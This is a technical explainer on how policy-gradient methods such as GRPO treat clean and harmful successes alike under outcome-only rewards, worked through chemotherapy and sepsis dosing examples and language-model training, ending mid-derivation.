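# Why policy gradients on outcome-only rewards treat successes with different side effects alike

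## Rewards, trajectories and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. A number called the reward measures how well each attempt went, and training shifts the program towards decisions that bring more reward. The system's designers choose the reward, and often base it only on how an attempt ended.

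Three hypothetical cancer patients each start a six-month course of chemotherapy. By the end, the first is alive and the drug has done her little harm. The second is also alive, but months of high doses have left him with serious toxic damage. The third has died. A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death gives them 1, 1 and 0, so it doesn't distinguish the first patient's clean survival from the second's harmful survival.

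### One dosing problem

Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate almost exactly this decision. Each step is one month. The program receives the tumour's current size and the level of toxicity, then picks a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. Larger doses shrink the tumour and raise the toxicity. The simulator then updates both numbers. A patient can die partway through, with a probability that depends on their condition. Otherwise, the run stops after six months.

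The *state*, written s, is the information the program has at a given step, which here is tumour size and toxicity. The *action*, a, is the dose. A *policy*, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks dose a in state s. An untrained policy might give each of the four doses a probability of about a quarter. A trained one might give the 0.7 dose a probability of 0.9 when the tumour is large and toxicity is still low, and give the 0.1 dose most of the probability once toxicity has risen.

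An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *trajectory*, τ, is the sequence of states and actions in it. For a patient, the trajectory is the whole course of treatment, such as a large tumour and no toxicity followed by a dose of 0.7, then a smaller tumour and some toxicity followed by a dose of 0.4, and so on. The *return*, R(τ), is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory.

An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final result. The conventional method that Xu, Kamra and Liu use for comparison has such a reward, with +1 for survival, −1 for death, and 0 at every earlier step. The return then equals the last reward, whatever happened along the way.

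A *side effect* is a harm that occurs along the way and is not part of the outcome that the reward scores. Toxicity is a side effect here because the policy receives its level every month as part of the state, but the reward does not depend on it. Whether something counts as a side effect therefore depends on the reward as well as on the drug. If a designer subtracted toxicity from the score, it would become part of what training optimizes. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) uses "negative side effects" more broadly, for what results when a reward function leaves out some of the designer's objectives or restrictions. Drug damage under a survival reward is one example.

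### The policy gradient

A policy of any size is a neural network, and training means adjusting its internal numbers so that the average return goes up. A *policy gradient* method does this in a loop. It runs the current policy on a batch of patients, records the return of each, and changes the network a little. At every step of every trajectory, it finds the direction that would make the chosen dose more likely in that state, and moves along it in proportion to how far the return exceeded a baseline. If the return fell short of the baseline, it moves the other way and the dose becomes less likely. As a formula:

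$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R(\tau) - b\bigr)\right]$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, and J(θ) is the policy's average return with those numbers. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change in θ raises that quantity fastest. E is an average over trajectories that the current policy produces, and the sum runs over the T steps of one trajectory. π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy assigned to the dose it picked at step t. R(τ) is the trajectory's return, and b is the baseline, a reference level such as the average return so far.

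The logarithm corrects for how often the policy picks each dose. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a dose that the policy rarely picks gets a larger update when it appears. Without that division, common doses would become more probable just because the policy picks them more often.

The formula follows from writing the average return as a sum over all possible trajectories of each one's probability times its return. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms: one for the patient's starting condition, one per step for the choice of dose, and one per step for the body's response to it. Only the dose terms depend on the policy, so the others drop out of the gradient. The method can therefore be used without knowing how the drug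 works or differentiating the reward. The return is a single number that multiplies the gradient of every dose term in the trajectory.

Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average direction, as long as b does not depend on the dose picked. The probabilities of the four doses always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own choices is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying that average by a fixed number still gives zero. The baseline reduces noise from one batch to the next. Xu, Kamra and Liu subtract a baseline for this reason, and let it vary only with the current state.

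The difference R(τ) − b is the *advantage*, the weight that an action receives in the update. Suppose three in ten simulated patients survive under the current policy, and the designer scores survival as 1 and death as 0 and sets b to 0.3. Every dose in a surviving patient's trajectory then gets +0.7, and every dose in a dying patient's trajectory gets −0.3. Some versions of the method weight each action by only the rewards that arrive from that step onwards. This makes no difference with an outcome-only reward, because the only reward arrives at the end.

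Giving all the doses in a trajectory the same weight is crude. If a patient dies in the fifth month, the second dose may have been right and the fourth a mistake, but the update makes both less likely. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory were responsible for its return. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites this problem as the reason mortality is a hard objective to train on, since death or survival becomes known only after a long series of decisions.

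Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method for language models that avoids training a second network to estimate returns. Instead, it samples several trajectories for the same task and computes the advantage of each relative to the others in the group. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper.

### Who uses outcome-only rewards

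The clearest record of the practice in medicine comes from research on sepsis, life-threatening organ failure in response to infection. Researchers usually divide hospital records into four-hour steps, and at each step the policy selects a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis*, trained their system on records from a Boston teaching hospital. A trajectory earned +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with death in hospital or within 90 days as the "sole defining factor" of the reward. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, used +15 and −15 at the last step and zero at every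 other step. Neither system learned by policy gradient. Both estimated the expected return of each action and chose the action with the highest estimate. They are therefore evidence of how designers write rewards, but not of how the update above uses them.

Whether outcomes are scored 0 or 1, ±15, or ±100 hardly matters for a policy gradient. Multiplying the 0-or-1 score by 30 and subtracting 15 gives ±15, and multiplying it by 200 and subtracting 100 gives ±100. The baseline changes in the same way as the returns, so every advantage is multiplied by the same factor and the direction of the update doesn't change.

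Survivors all score alike except for a small effect of discounting, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is. Komorowski and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. Their records cover up to 72 hours, or 18 steps, so a survivor's +100 is worth roughly 84 at the first decision of a full-length record and more in a shorter one. Discounting therefore separates survivors by the length of their records, not by what the treatment did to them.

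The designer still has to decide what counts as the final outcome. Raghu and colleagues preferred to use death in hospital rather than death within 90 days, because much can happen to a patient in three months that the data do not show. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, measure the outcome even earlier, at discharge from intensive care, arguing that a program should be judged only on outcomes within its control. A patient who leaves hospital and dies on day 60 would count as a death under the 90-day rule but as a survivor under the other two.

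*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) divides earlier work on critically ill patients into papers that use only a reward for the final outcome and papers that also use intermediate rewards. It gives three examples of each, with the Komorowski system in the first group. *medR* lists a reward of ±100 with no intermediate terms among the standard designs in clinical reinforcement learning, with precedents for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. Many groups keep a large final reward and add smaller ones before it. Xu, Habib and colleagues complain that even in these designs, the final reward is often weighted so heavily that it overwhelms the others.

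Developers of language models also use this kind of reward. Verma describes training in which a program checks whether the model's final answer exactly matches the known one, or runs a unit test, which is an automatic check that a piece of code does what it should. The state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the trajectory is the whole response, including its working. A code change that passes its tests but breaks something they don't cover is the coding equivalent of a harmful survival.

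### Why designers choose them

Outcome-only rewards are easy to check. Hospital records already show whether the patient died, and a computer can run a unit test thousands of times without anyone reading the code. Nobody has to put a number on side effects such as a month of nausea or a damaged kidney. Even so, the chosen outcome is sometimes missing from the data. The second database on which Komorowski and colleagues tested their system did not record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead.

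The other reason is that the alternative, a hand-made reward for signs of progress along the way, is easy to get wrong. In sepsis, such rewards usually use the SOFA score, which summarizes how badly the organs are failing, and lactate, a blood marker of tissue short of oxygen. Later in 2017, the Raghu group added both to its ±15 outcome reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. A one-point rise in SOFA lowered the reward by 0.125, which is 1/120 of the reward for survival. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave ±25 at the end and subtracted a full point for the same rise, or 1/25 of the reward for survival. Both papers report that the researchers tried several settings and kept one; neither derives its numbers from anything clinical. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical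 World Model* (2026) reuses the 2017 constants unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* calls such choices mostly ad hoc and adds that researchers typically do not verify whether maximizing the resulting sum is a reasonable clinical goal.

Riachi and colleagues describe a case where adding SOFA terms to the reward may have misled the policy. The Raghu group's policy, trained with these terms, recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. The group attributed this to a shortage of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues, cited by Riachi and colleagues, also pointed to the reward. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, severe patients have high SOFA scores, and the reward penalized high scores, so aggressive treatment was associated with poor returns in the data. The records included no severe patients whom doctors had left untreated, so nothing in them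 showed that neglect would have been worse. A survival-only reward would have faced the same gap in the records, so the case is not clear evidence against the SOFA terms, but they did add a second source of error.

Xu, Habib and colleagues give a simpler example of the danger, a rule that gives a reward of +1 whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80. This rule is likely to favour whatever drug moves the reading into that range, whether or not the patient is getting better. A reward for survival is harder to obtain without helping the patient. Riachi and colleagues judge yes-or-no rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on the SOFA organ-failure score.

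They also note that a single reward at the end of a long trajectory makes credit assignment harder and requires more data, which is a serious problem when the data are a fixed set of past patients. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes GYMIC, a sepsis simulator whose basic reward reflects only discharge or death. Its builders added a SOFA term to make training easier. Some researchers go further and stop using the final outcome as the main signal. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA, which it describes as more suitable than a purely terminal outcome for judging a sequence of treatments.

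Those objections concern how fast and how reliably a policy learns to keep patients alive. Riachi and colleagues also object that a yes-or-no reward leaves no room for secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower bill. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a binary endpoint treats two survivors the same even when their complications and recovery differ widely.

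## How one update weighs two survivals

Tan and colleagues' complaint about binary endpoints follows from a line of algebra. Take a clean survival, τ_c, and a harmful survival, τ_h, and write r(survived) for what survival earns under an outcome-only reward. For any baseline b that the two trajectories share,

$$R(\tau_c) - b \;=\; r(\text{survived}) - b \;=\; R(\tau_h) - b$$

The two advantages are equal, so every dose in both trajectories gets the same weight. With the earlier baseline of 0.3, a dose that shrank the tumour harmlessly and a dose that damaged a kidney both get +0.7. Because toxicity is part of the state, the update raises the probability of giving this dose at this level of toxicity, but toxicity does not affect how strongly the update raises that probability.

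Two survivors' doses can get equal weight and still change in probability by different amounts. Most policy networks compute a score for each dose and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The push on the chosen dose's score is then the advantage times 1 − π(a|s). At an advantage of 0.7, that is 0.63 for a dose the policy picks one time in ten and 0.07 for a dose it picks nine times in ten. The difference comes from the probabilities the policy already assigned to the doses, and it would be the same if the two survivors' side effects were swapped.

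Language models trained on final answers behave the same way. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that a positive advantage reinforces every step of a response equally, including steps that did not contribute to the answer.

### A group of four

As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines it, GRPO's advantage for trajectory i in a group of G is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

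$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every action in the trajectory then gets A_i, whether it is a dose or a token (a language model's next fragment of text).

Suppose the policy treats the same simulated patient four times. One run ends in a clean survival, two in harmful survivals and one in death, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared deviations are 0.0625 for each survival and 0.5625 for the death. They add up to 0.75, so the variance is 0.75/4 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

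| Trajectory | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean survival | 1 | +0.25 | +0.577 |
| Harmful survival | 1 | +0.25 | +0.577 |
| Harmful survival | 1 | +0.25 | +0.577 |
| Death | 0 | −0.75 | −1.732 |

The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. That would make the advantages +0.5 and −1.5, and the three survivors would still have equal advantages.

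The GRPO formula can distinguish the survivors if their rewards differ. If the designer scored a harmful survival at 0.5, the rewards would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update would then favour the clean survivor's doses and give no weight to the harmful survivors' doses. The distinction is lost when the reward assigns both kinds of survival a 1, before GRPO computes the advantages.

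### When everyone survives

If a third harmful survival replaces the death, all four rewards are 1, so the mean is 1 and both the deviations and the standard deviation are zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective then has zero gradient. Each term in that part is a multiple of the advantage, so the sum is zero whatever the network's parameters are. A group of one clean survival and three harmful ones therefore produces no update, apart from the effect of any penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

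*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) measures this on 190 mathematics problems that a small language model either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. On these problems the advantage vanished, and the penalty dominated the update. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, likewise saw the policy's training loss drop to zero on easy problems once accuracy reached 100%.

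Groups in which every run ends in survival become more common as the policy improves. If each run independently ends in survival with probability 0.9, all four runs survive about 66% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the figure is 96%. Larger groups delay the effect without removing it. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 responses per question, and at 0.99 all 64 would succeed about 53% of the time. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) puts all-correct groups in the same "gradient dead zone" as all-wrong ones and treats both as wasted computation. That is fair if only survival matters, since four survivals leave nothing more to learn. But once a policy almost always keeps patients alive, its remaining faults are mostly side effects, and most groups give it no reward signal.

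With a fixed baseline of b = 0.3, four survivors would instead each get an advantage of +0.7, and the update would change the policy. But if the policy always keeps the patient alive, these changes average to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

Changing the reward restores the learning signal in these groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SCOPE-RL* that a right-or-wrong reward has zero variance exactly when a group is all correct or all wrong, and that it cannot distinguish a well-organized correct solution from a redundant or locally flawed one. The second stage of their training keeps the GRPO update but changes the reward. A wrong answer still gets 0, but the reward for a correct one depends on its steps. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and the reward rises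 with the share of useful steps and falls with the shares of the other kinds.

On one set of mathematics problems, this second stage raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and cut the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, and the evaluation used the same five labels that training had rewarded, although with different judges. Still, the quality of correct solutions changed while accuracy stayed nearly constant, and a right-or-wrong reward could not have measured that change.

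### A flat top

Like a single update, the objective as a whole treats harmful and clean survivals alike. Survival scores 1 and death scores 0, so a policy's average return J is its probability of survival. Suppose a change to the policy shifts probability δ from harmful survivals to clean ones and leaves the probability of death the same. J loses δ × 1 and gains δ × 1, so it doesn't change.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the result for language models. A verifier v assigns each possible output y a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not, and q is a probability distribution over outputs. Then

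$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[v] = \sum_{y} q(y)\,v(y) = q(\mathcal{Y}_1) \le 1$$

where 𝒴₁ is the set of valid outputs and q(𝒴₁) is the total probability that q gives them. The sum reaches 1 exactly when q puts no probability on invalid outputs. How q divides its probability among the valid ones does not enter the formula. So as soon as there are two valid outputs, infinitely many distributions attain the maximum, since any mixture of the two will do, and the objective is flat across all of them.

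Dymetman's toy example has five outputs, three of them valid. A policy that always produces the first valid output scores 1, and so does a policy that produces the three valid outputs with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman is concerned with variety, because models trained this way often end up producing only a few of the correct answers they could once give. But the proof doesn't depend on how the valid outputs differ. Suppose the outputs are courses of treatment and "valid" means that the patient lived. Then a policy that always leads to clean survival, one that always leads to harmful survival, and one that leads to each half the time all score 1.

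A dosing policy has less control than a language model, because it chooses only the doses and the patient's body determines the response. It may be that no policy can save every patient. The maximum average return is then the highest survival rate any policy can reach, and all policies that reach it tie. Policies below the maximum also tie if their survival rates are equal. Two policies that each save 70% of patients have the same average return, even if one leaves most of its survivors with organ damage. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can break these ties, but it favors the policy closer to the reference, which may not be the less harmful one.

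### Time, length and difficulty

Several common features of training do give two survivors different weights. Discounting is the oldest of them. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study a reward of 1 for success that shrinks by a factor γ for each step before it arrives. For γ close to 1, the discounted return is approximately

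$$J_\gamma(\pi) \approx p(\pi)\,\bigl[\,1 - (1-\gamma)\,(L(\pi) - 1)\,\bigr]$$

where p(π) is the policy's probability of success and L(π) is the average number of steps in its successful trajectories. The probability of success dominates. Among policies with equal success, the one with the shortest successful trajectories wins. When the group trained language models this way on mathematics problems, the responses became shorter and accuracy held up. The discount has to be mild, though. A policy that always succeeds at step three loses to one that succeeds nine times in ten at step two once γ falls below 0.9.

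Discounting therefore narrows the flat set, but it does so by favoring shorter treatments. In Xu, Kamra and Liu's simulator every survivor's treatment lasts six months, so the tie would remain. Where lengths vary, discounting can favor either the harmful or the clean survivals. Suppose that in the group of four, the harmful survivors took high doses and finished in four months, while the clean survivor took six. With γ at 0.99, the rewards are 0.970 for each harmful survival, 0.951 for the clean one and 0 for the death. The advantages are then +0.593 for each harmful survival and +0.546 for the clean one. If toxicity had instead made the harmful survivors' treatment longer than six months, the clean survival would have had the larger advantage.

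The effect is much larger in a group without a death. In a group with three harmful survivals at 0.970 and one clean survival at 0.951, the rewards differ by only 0.019, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also tiny. The harmful survivals each get an advantage of +0.577, and the clean one gets −1.732, the same as the dead patient in the original group. The update would otherwise be zero, but it pushes against the clean survivor's doses because that treatment took two months longer.

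Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty for every step has the same effect as discounting. A designer could instead penalize each step for the toxicity it caused. This would distinguish survivors by harm, but the reward would no longer be outcome-only.

GRPO's original objective also makes the update depend on length, by dividing each trajectory's contribution by its number of tokens. At an advantage of +0.577, each dose in a six-dose survival gets 0.096 and each dose in a four-dose survival gets 0.144. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a bias towards brevity in correct answers, and found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, the method from which GRPO descends. Fatemi and colleagues object that the division alone doesn't establish such a bias, because a longer response also adds more terms to the sum. Their own theorem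 still implies that, of two correct responses with the same advantage and equally likely first tokens, the shorter one generally receives the stronger reinforcement.

How much this matters depends on the method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses. One simple remedy, used in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, is to stop dividing by length and by the standard deviation. Another, used in the DAPO variant, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, according to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). Both remedies give every token in the group the same divisor, so two survivals of different lengths tie exactly again.

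Survivors from different groups can also have different weights. If only one of four runs for a gravely ill patient ends in survival, that survivor gets a weight of +1.732, three times that of a survivor in the original group. The weight is larger because that patient survives less often, so it would be the same even if the lone survivor had terrible side effects and the survivors in the original group had none.

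### What "cannot separate" means

If two trajectories for the same task have the same outcome, length and baseline, an outcome-only reward gives every action in both the same weight. Moving probability from one trajectory to the other also leaves the expected reward unchanged. A baseline that varies with the patient's state can make the weights differ at particular steps, but it adds nothing to the average update. Training can still affect side effects indirectly, because if toxic doses also kill patients, the deaths will count against those doses.

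Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove an identity that measures this indirect effect. Mark any subset of a group of n trajectories, such as those with serious toxicity. Let p be the marked fraction, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ the success rate of the marked trajectories minus that of the unmarked ones. Then

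$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{marked}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

The identity holds because there are np marked trajectories, and their success rate exceeds the group mean by (1 − p)Δ. The mark affects the total only through Δ.

In the original group of four, suppose that the patient who died had also suffered serious toxicity. Two of the three marked trajectories then ended in survival, as did the only unmarked one. Δ is −1/3 and the marked advantages add up to −0.577, so overall the update penalises toxicity. Suppose instead that the patient died of an undertreated tumour, without toxicity. Both marked trajectories then ended in survival, but only one of the two unmarked ones did. Δ is +1/2 and the marked advantages add up to +1.155, so the update reinforces toxicity. The two survivors' injuries are the same in both cases, and only the dead patient's toxicity differs. If toxic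 and non-toxic courses had the same survival rate, the marked advantages would add up to zero.

The identity adds up advantages, but the full gradient also depends on how each action's probability responds to the network's parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues use the identity to interpret Search-R1, a method that trains a language model to look up documents and rewards it for a correct final answer. They marked the trajectories that had retrieved a document containing the answer. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with Search-R1 raised its accuracy on all seven question sets they tested. The share of correct answers that the retrieved documents supported fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue, but its average over all seven sets hardly changed (75.0% before, 76.9% after). Their explanation is that the model could often answer from memory, which narrowed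 the gap in success between trajectories with and without evidence. That explanation is consistent with the identity, but the figures don't prove it.

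## What decides the side effects when the reward does not

A reward that gives the same score to survivals with and without harmful side effects does not determine how often a trained policy produces each kind. That depends on how often each kind occurred when training began, how strongly a penalty keeps the policy close to its reference policy, and whether the harm itself changes a patient's chance of surviving.

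### Starting frequency

Suppose the policy picks a whole course of treatment at once. It has three options, which end in clean survival, harmful survival and death, and it starts by picking them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, use this simplification to study how training treats outcomes with equal rewards. As before, the softmax function turns the policy's score for each option, z_i, into a probability:

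$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training is exact gradient ascent, which uses the true average gradient instead of an estimate from a batch of patients, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

The average return is J = Σ p_k r_k. Raising the score z_i raises p_i and lowers the other probabilities. Differentiating the softmax gives p_i(1 − p_i) for the change in p_i and −p_i p_k for the change in any other p_k. The gradient of the return is therefore

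$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - J) = p_i a_i$$

where a_i is the advantage of option i, with the average return as the baseline. The softmax denominator cancels in a ratio, so log(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j. In the limit of small steps, each score changes at the rate p_i a_i, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The two survivals both earn 1, so they share an advantage of 1 − J, which is the probability of death. Writing h for harmful survival, c for clean survival and d for death,

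$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_h}{p_c} = p_d\,(p_h - p_c)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever harmful survivals are more common than clean ones. It has no term for harm, so if clean survivals had started out more common, their lead would have grown in the same way.

One step of size 1 from the starting probabilities works out as follows.

| Course ends in | Start | Advantage | Change in score | After one step |
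|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean survival | 0.100 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| Harmful survival | 0.300 | +0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Death | 0.600 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

Each probability in the last column is the starting probability times the exponential of its score change, divided by the sum of all three products so that the column adds up to 1. The ratio of harmful to clean survivals rises from 3.00 to 3.38.

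A single sample moves a rare course's score further than a common one's, because the push includes the factor 1 − p, which is 0.9 for the clean course and 0.7 for the harmful one. But the policy picks the harmful course three times as often, so the harmful course gets the larger push on average (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) analyses a softmax policy with two equally rewarded actions and identifies this multiplication by the policy's own probability as a key difference from maximum-likelihood training, where a fixed set of examples determines how often each action is reinforced.

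The equations for this example have an exact solution. If S is the probability of survival and ρ is the harmful-to-clean ratio, then throughout training

$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{3}{16}\cdot\frac{(\rho-1)^3(\rho+1)}{\rho^2}$$

| Survival | Clean | Harmful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 99% | 4% | 95% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 74 |

Clean survivals become slightly more common at first, then less common. By the time 99% of patients survive, clean survivals are less than half as common as before training, although they receive the same reward as harmful survivals and a higher reward than deaths.

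The drift weakens as survival nears certainty, because the survivors' advantage equals the probability of death. The logarithm of the ratio rises at a rate of 0.12 at the start, but only about 0.009 at 99% survival. The ratio never stops growing, and it roughly triples with each further tenfold cut in deaths, though each cut takes about ten times as long as the one before.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same behaviour for GRPO. They group a language model's responses into modes, or recurring ways of solving a problem, and show that with exact averages the correct mode that starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the drift fades more slowly, roughly with the square root of the failure rate instead of the failure rate itself. But this division scales all three advantages equally, so the percentages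 in the table hold for GRPO too. A mode that starts at zero probability stays there, so training on survival won't introduce a clean course if the starting policy never tries one.

The model also covers unreliable graders, such as unit tests that pass some broken code. As long as the grader approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones and errs equally often on every correct mode, its errors slow the process but don't change which mode comes to dominate.

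Real training uses sampled runs, so chance matters when groups are small. A group of four runs from the starting policy contains no clean survival 66% of the time. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations, which are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, to genetic drift in a small population. A few lucky groups early on could make the rarer kind of survival the more common one, and the feedback would then favour it.

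The choice of optimiser matters too. Rad and colleagues also describe mirror ascent, which limits how far each step moves the probabilities, whereas plain gradient ascent limits the change in the scores. A mirror-ascent step of size η multiplies each probability by e^(ηa) and rescales. Both survivals get the same multiplier, so a step of size 1 gives 0.161, 0.483 and 0.356, and the ratio is still exactly 3. The drift between tied outcomes therefore comes from plain gradient ascent on softmax scores, and Sinha and colleagues go too far when they claim in their abstract that collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm. They also say there that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward. This is true of mirror ascent but not of their own theorem, the formula above, in which tied outcomes drift apart.

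### The pull of the reference policy

Many designers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the policy as it was before training. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's trajectories of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them. With a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

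$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one trajectory to another must leave the objective unchanged. That requires R(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) to be the same number for every trajectory, and solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

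where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a harmful and a clean survival, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\tau_h)}{\pi^*(\tau_c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_c)}\;e^{(R(\tau_h)-R(\tau_c))/\beta}$$

When the rewards tie, the exponential equals 1 and β drops out. If the reference policy has three harmful survivals for each clean one, the optimal policy has exactly the same ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and illustrates it with a small simulation, in which one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training.

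With the example's starting policy as the reference and β = 0.2, the optimum has 99% survival, of which about 25 percentage points are clean and 74 harmful. Unpenalised gradient ascent reaches the same survival rate with 4% clean and 95% harmful. The penalty holds the ratio of harmful to clean survivals because it acts as a correction to the reward. If the ratio rose from 3 to 8, the correction would make a harmful survival's effective reward about 0.2 lower than a clean one's, and the update would push the ratio back down.

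As β approaches zero, the probability of death under the optimal policy also goes to zero and the survivals keep their proportions, which here gives 0.25 clean and 0.75 harmful. Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model*: the reference policy with every failure removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Of all the distributions that never fail, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Reaching this limit requires some penalty, however small, because without one all policies that always succeed earn the same expected reward.

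Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, explicitly train language models to match the filtered model. They approximate it using a family of divergences, some of which favour precision and others coverage of many correct answers. On a theorem-proving benchmark, they report the best coverage of the methods they compared. In the patient example, matching the filtered model would keep the ratio at 3.

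Keeping the reference ratio protects patients only as well as the reference policy did. If the reference policy came from doctors who routinely gave high doses, and a hundred patients survived with harm for each one who survived without it, the optimum would have the same ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues define a solution as diverse only if all the high-reward answers are likely, so they count such lopsided optima as collapse, which explains their title.

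One proposed remedy adds a bonus to good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. At β = 0.2, a clean survival in the example would earn 1 + 0.2 × log 3, or about 1.22, and the optimal policy would produce clean and harmful survivals equally often. The bonus depends on rarity, so harmful survivals would have received it if they had been the rarer kind.

### When the policy cannot reach the optimum

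The formula for π* assumes that the policy can produce any distribution over trajectories, but a dosing policy can't, because it doesn't control the body's response. If the same course of doses sometimes leads to clean survival and sometimes to harmful survival, the policy can't adjust the probabilities of the two outcomes separately. The exact ratio of 3 holds when each course has a fixed result, as in the example.

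Networks also have limits of their own. Dymetman notes that for some models and some checks of validity, no standard language model can represent the filtered model. The optimiser must then choose among imperfect policies, and the difference in objective between policies π′ and π is

$$J_\beta(\pi') - J_\beta(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\,(K' - K)$$

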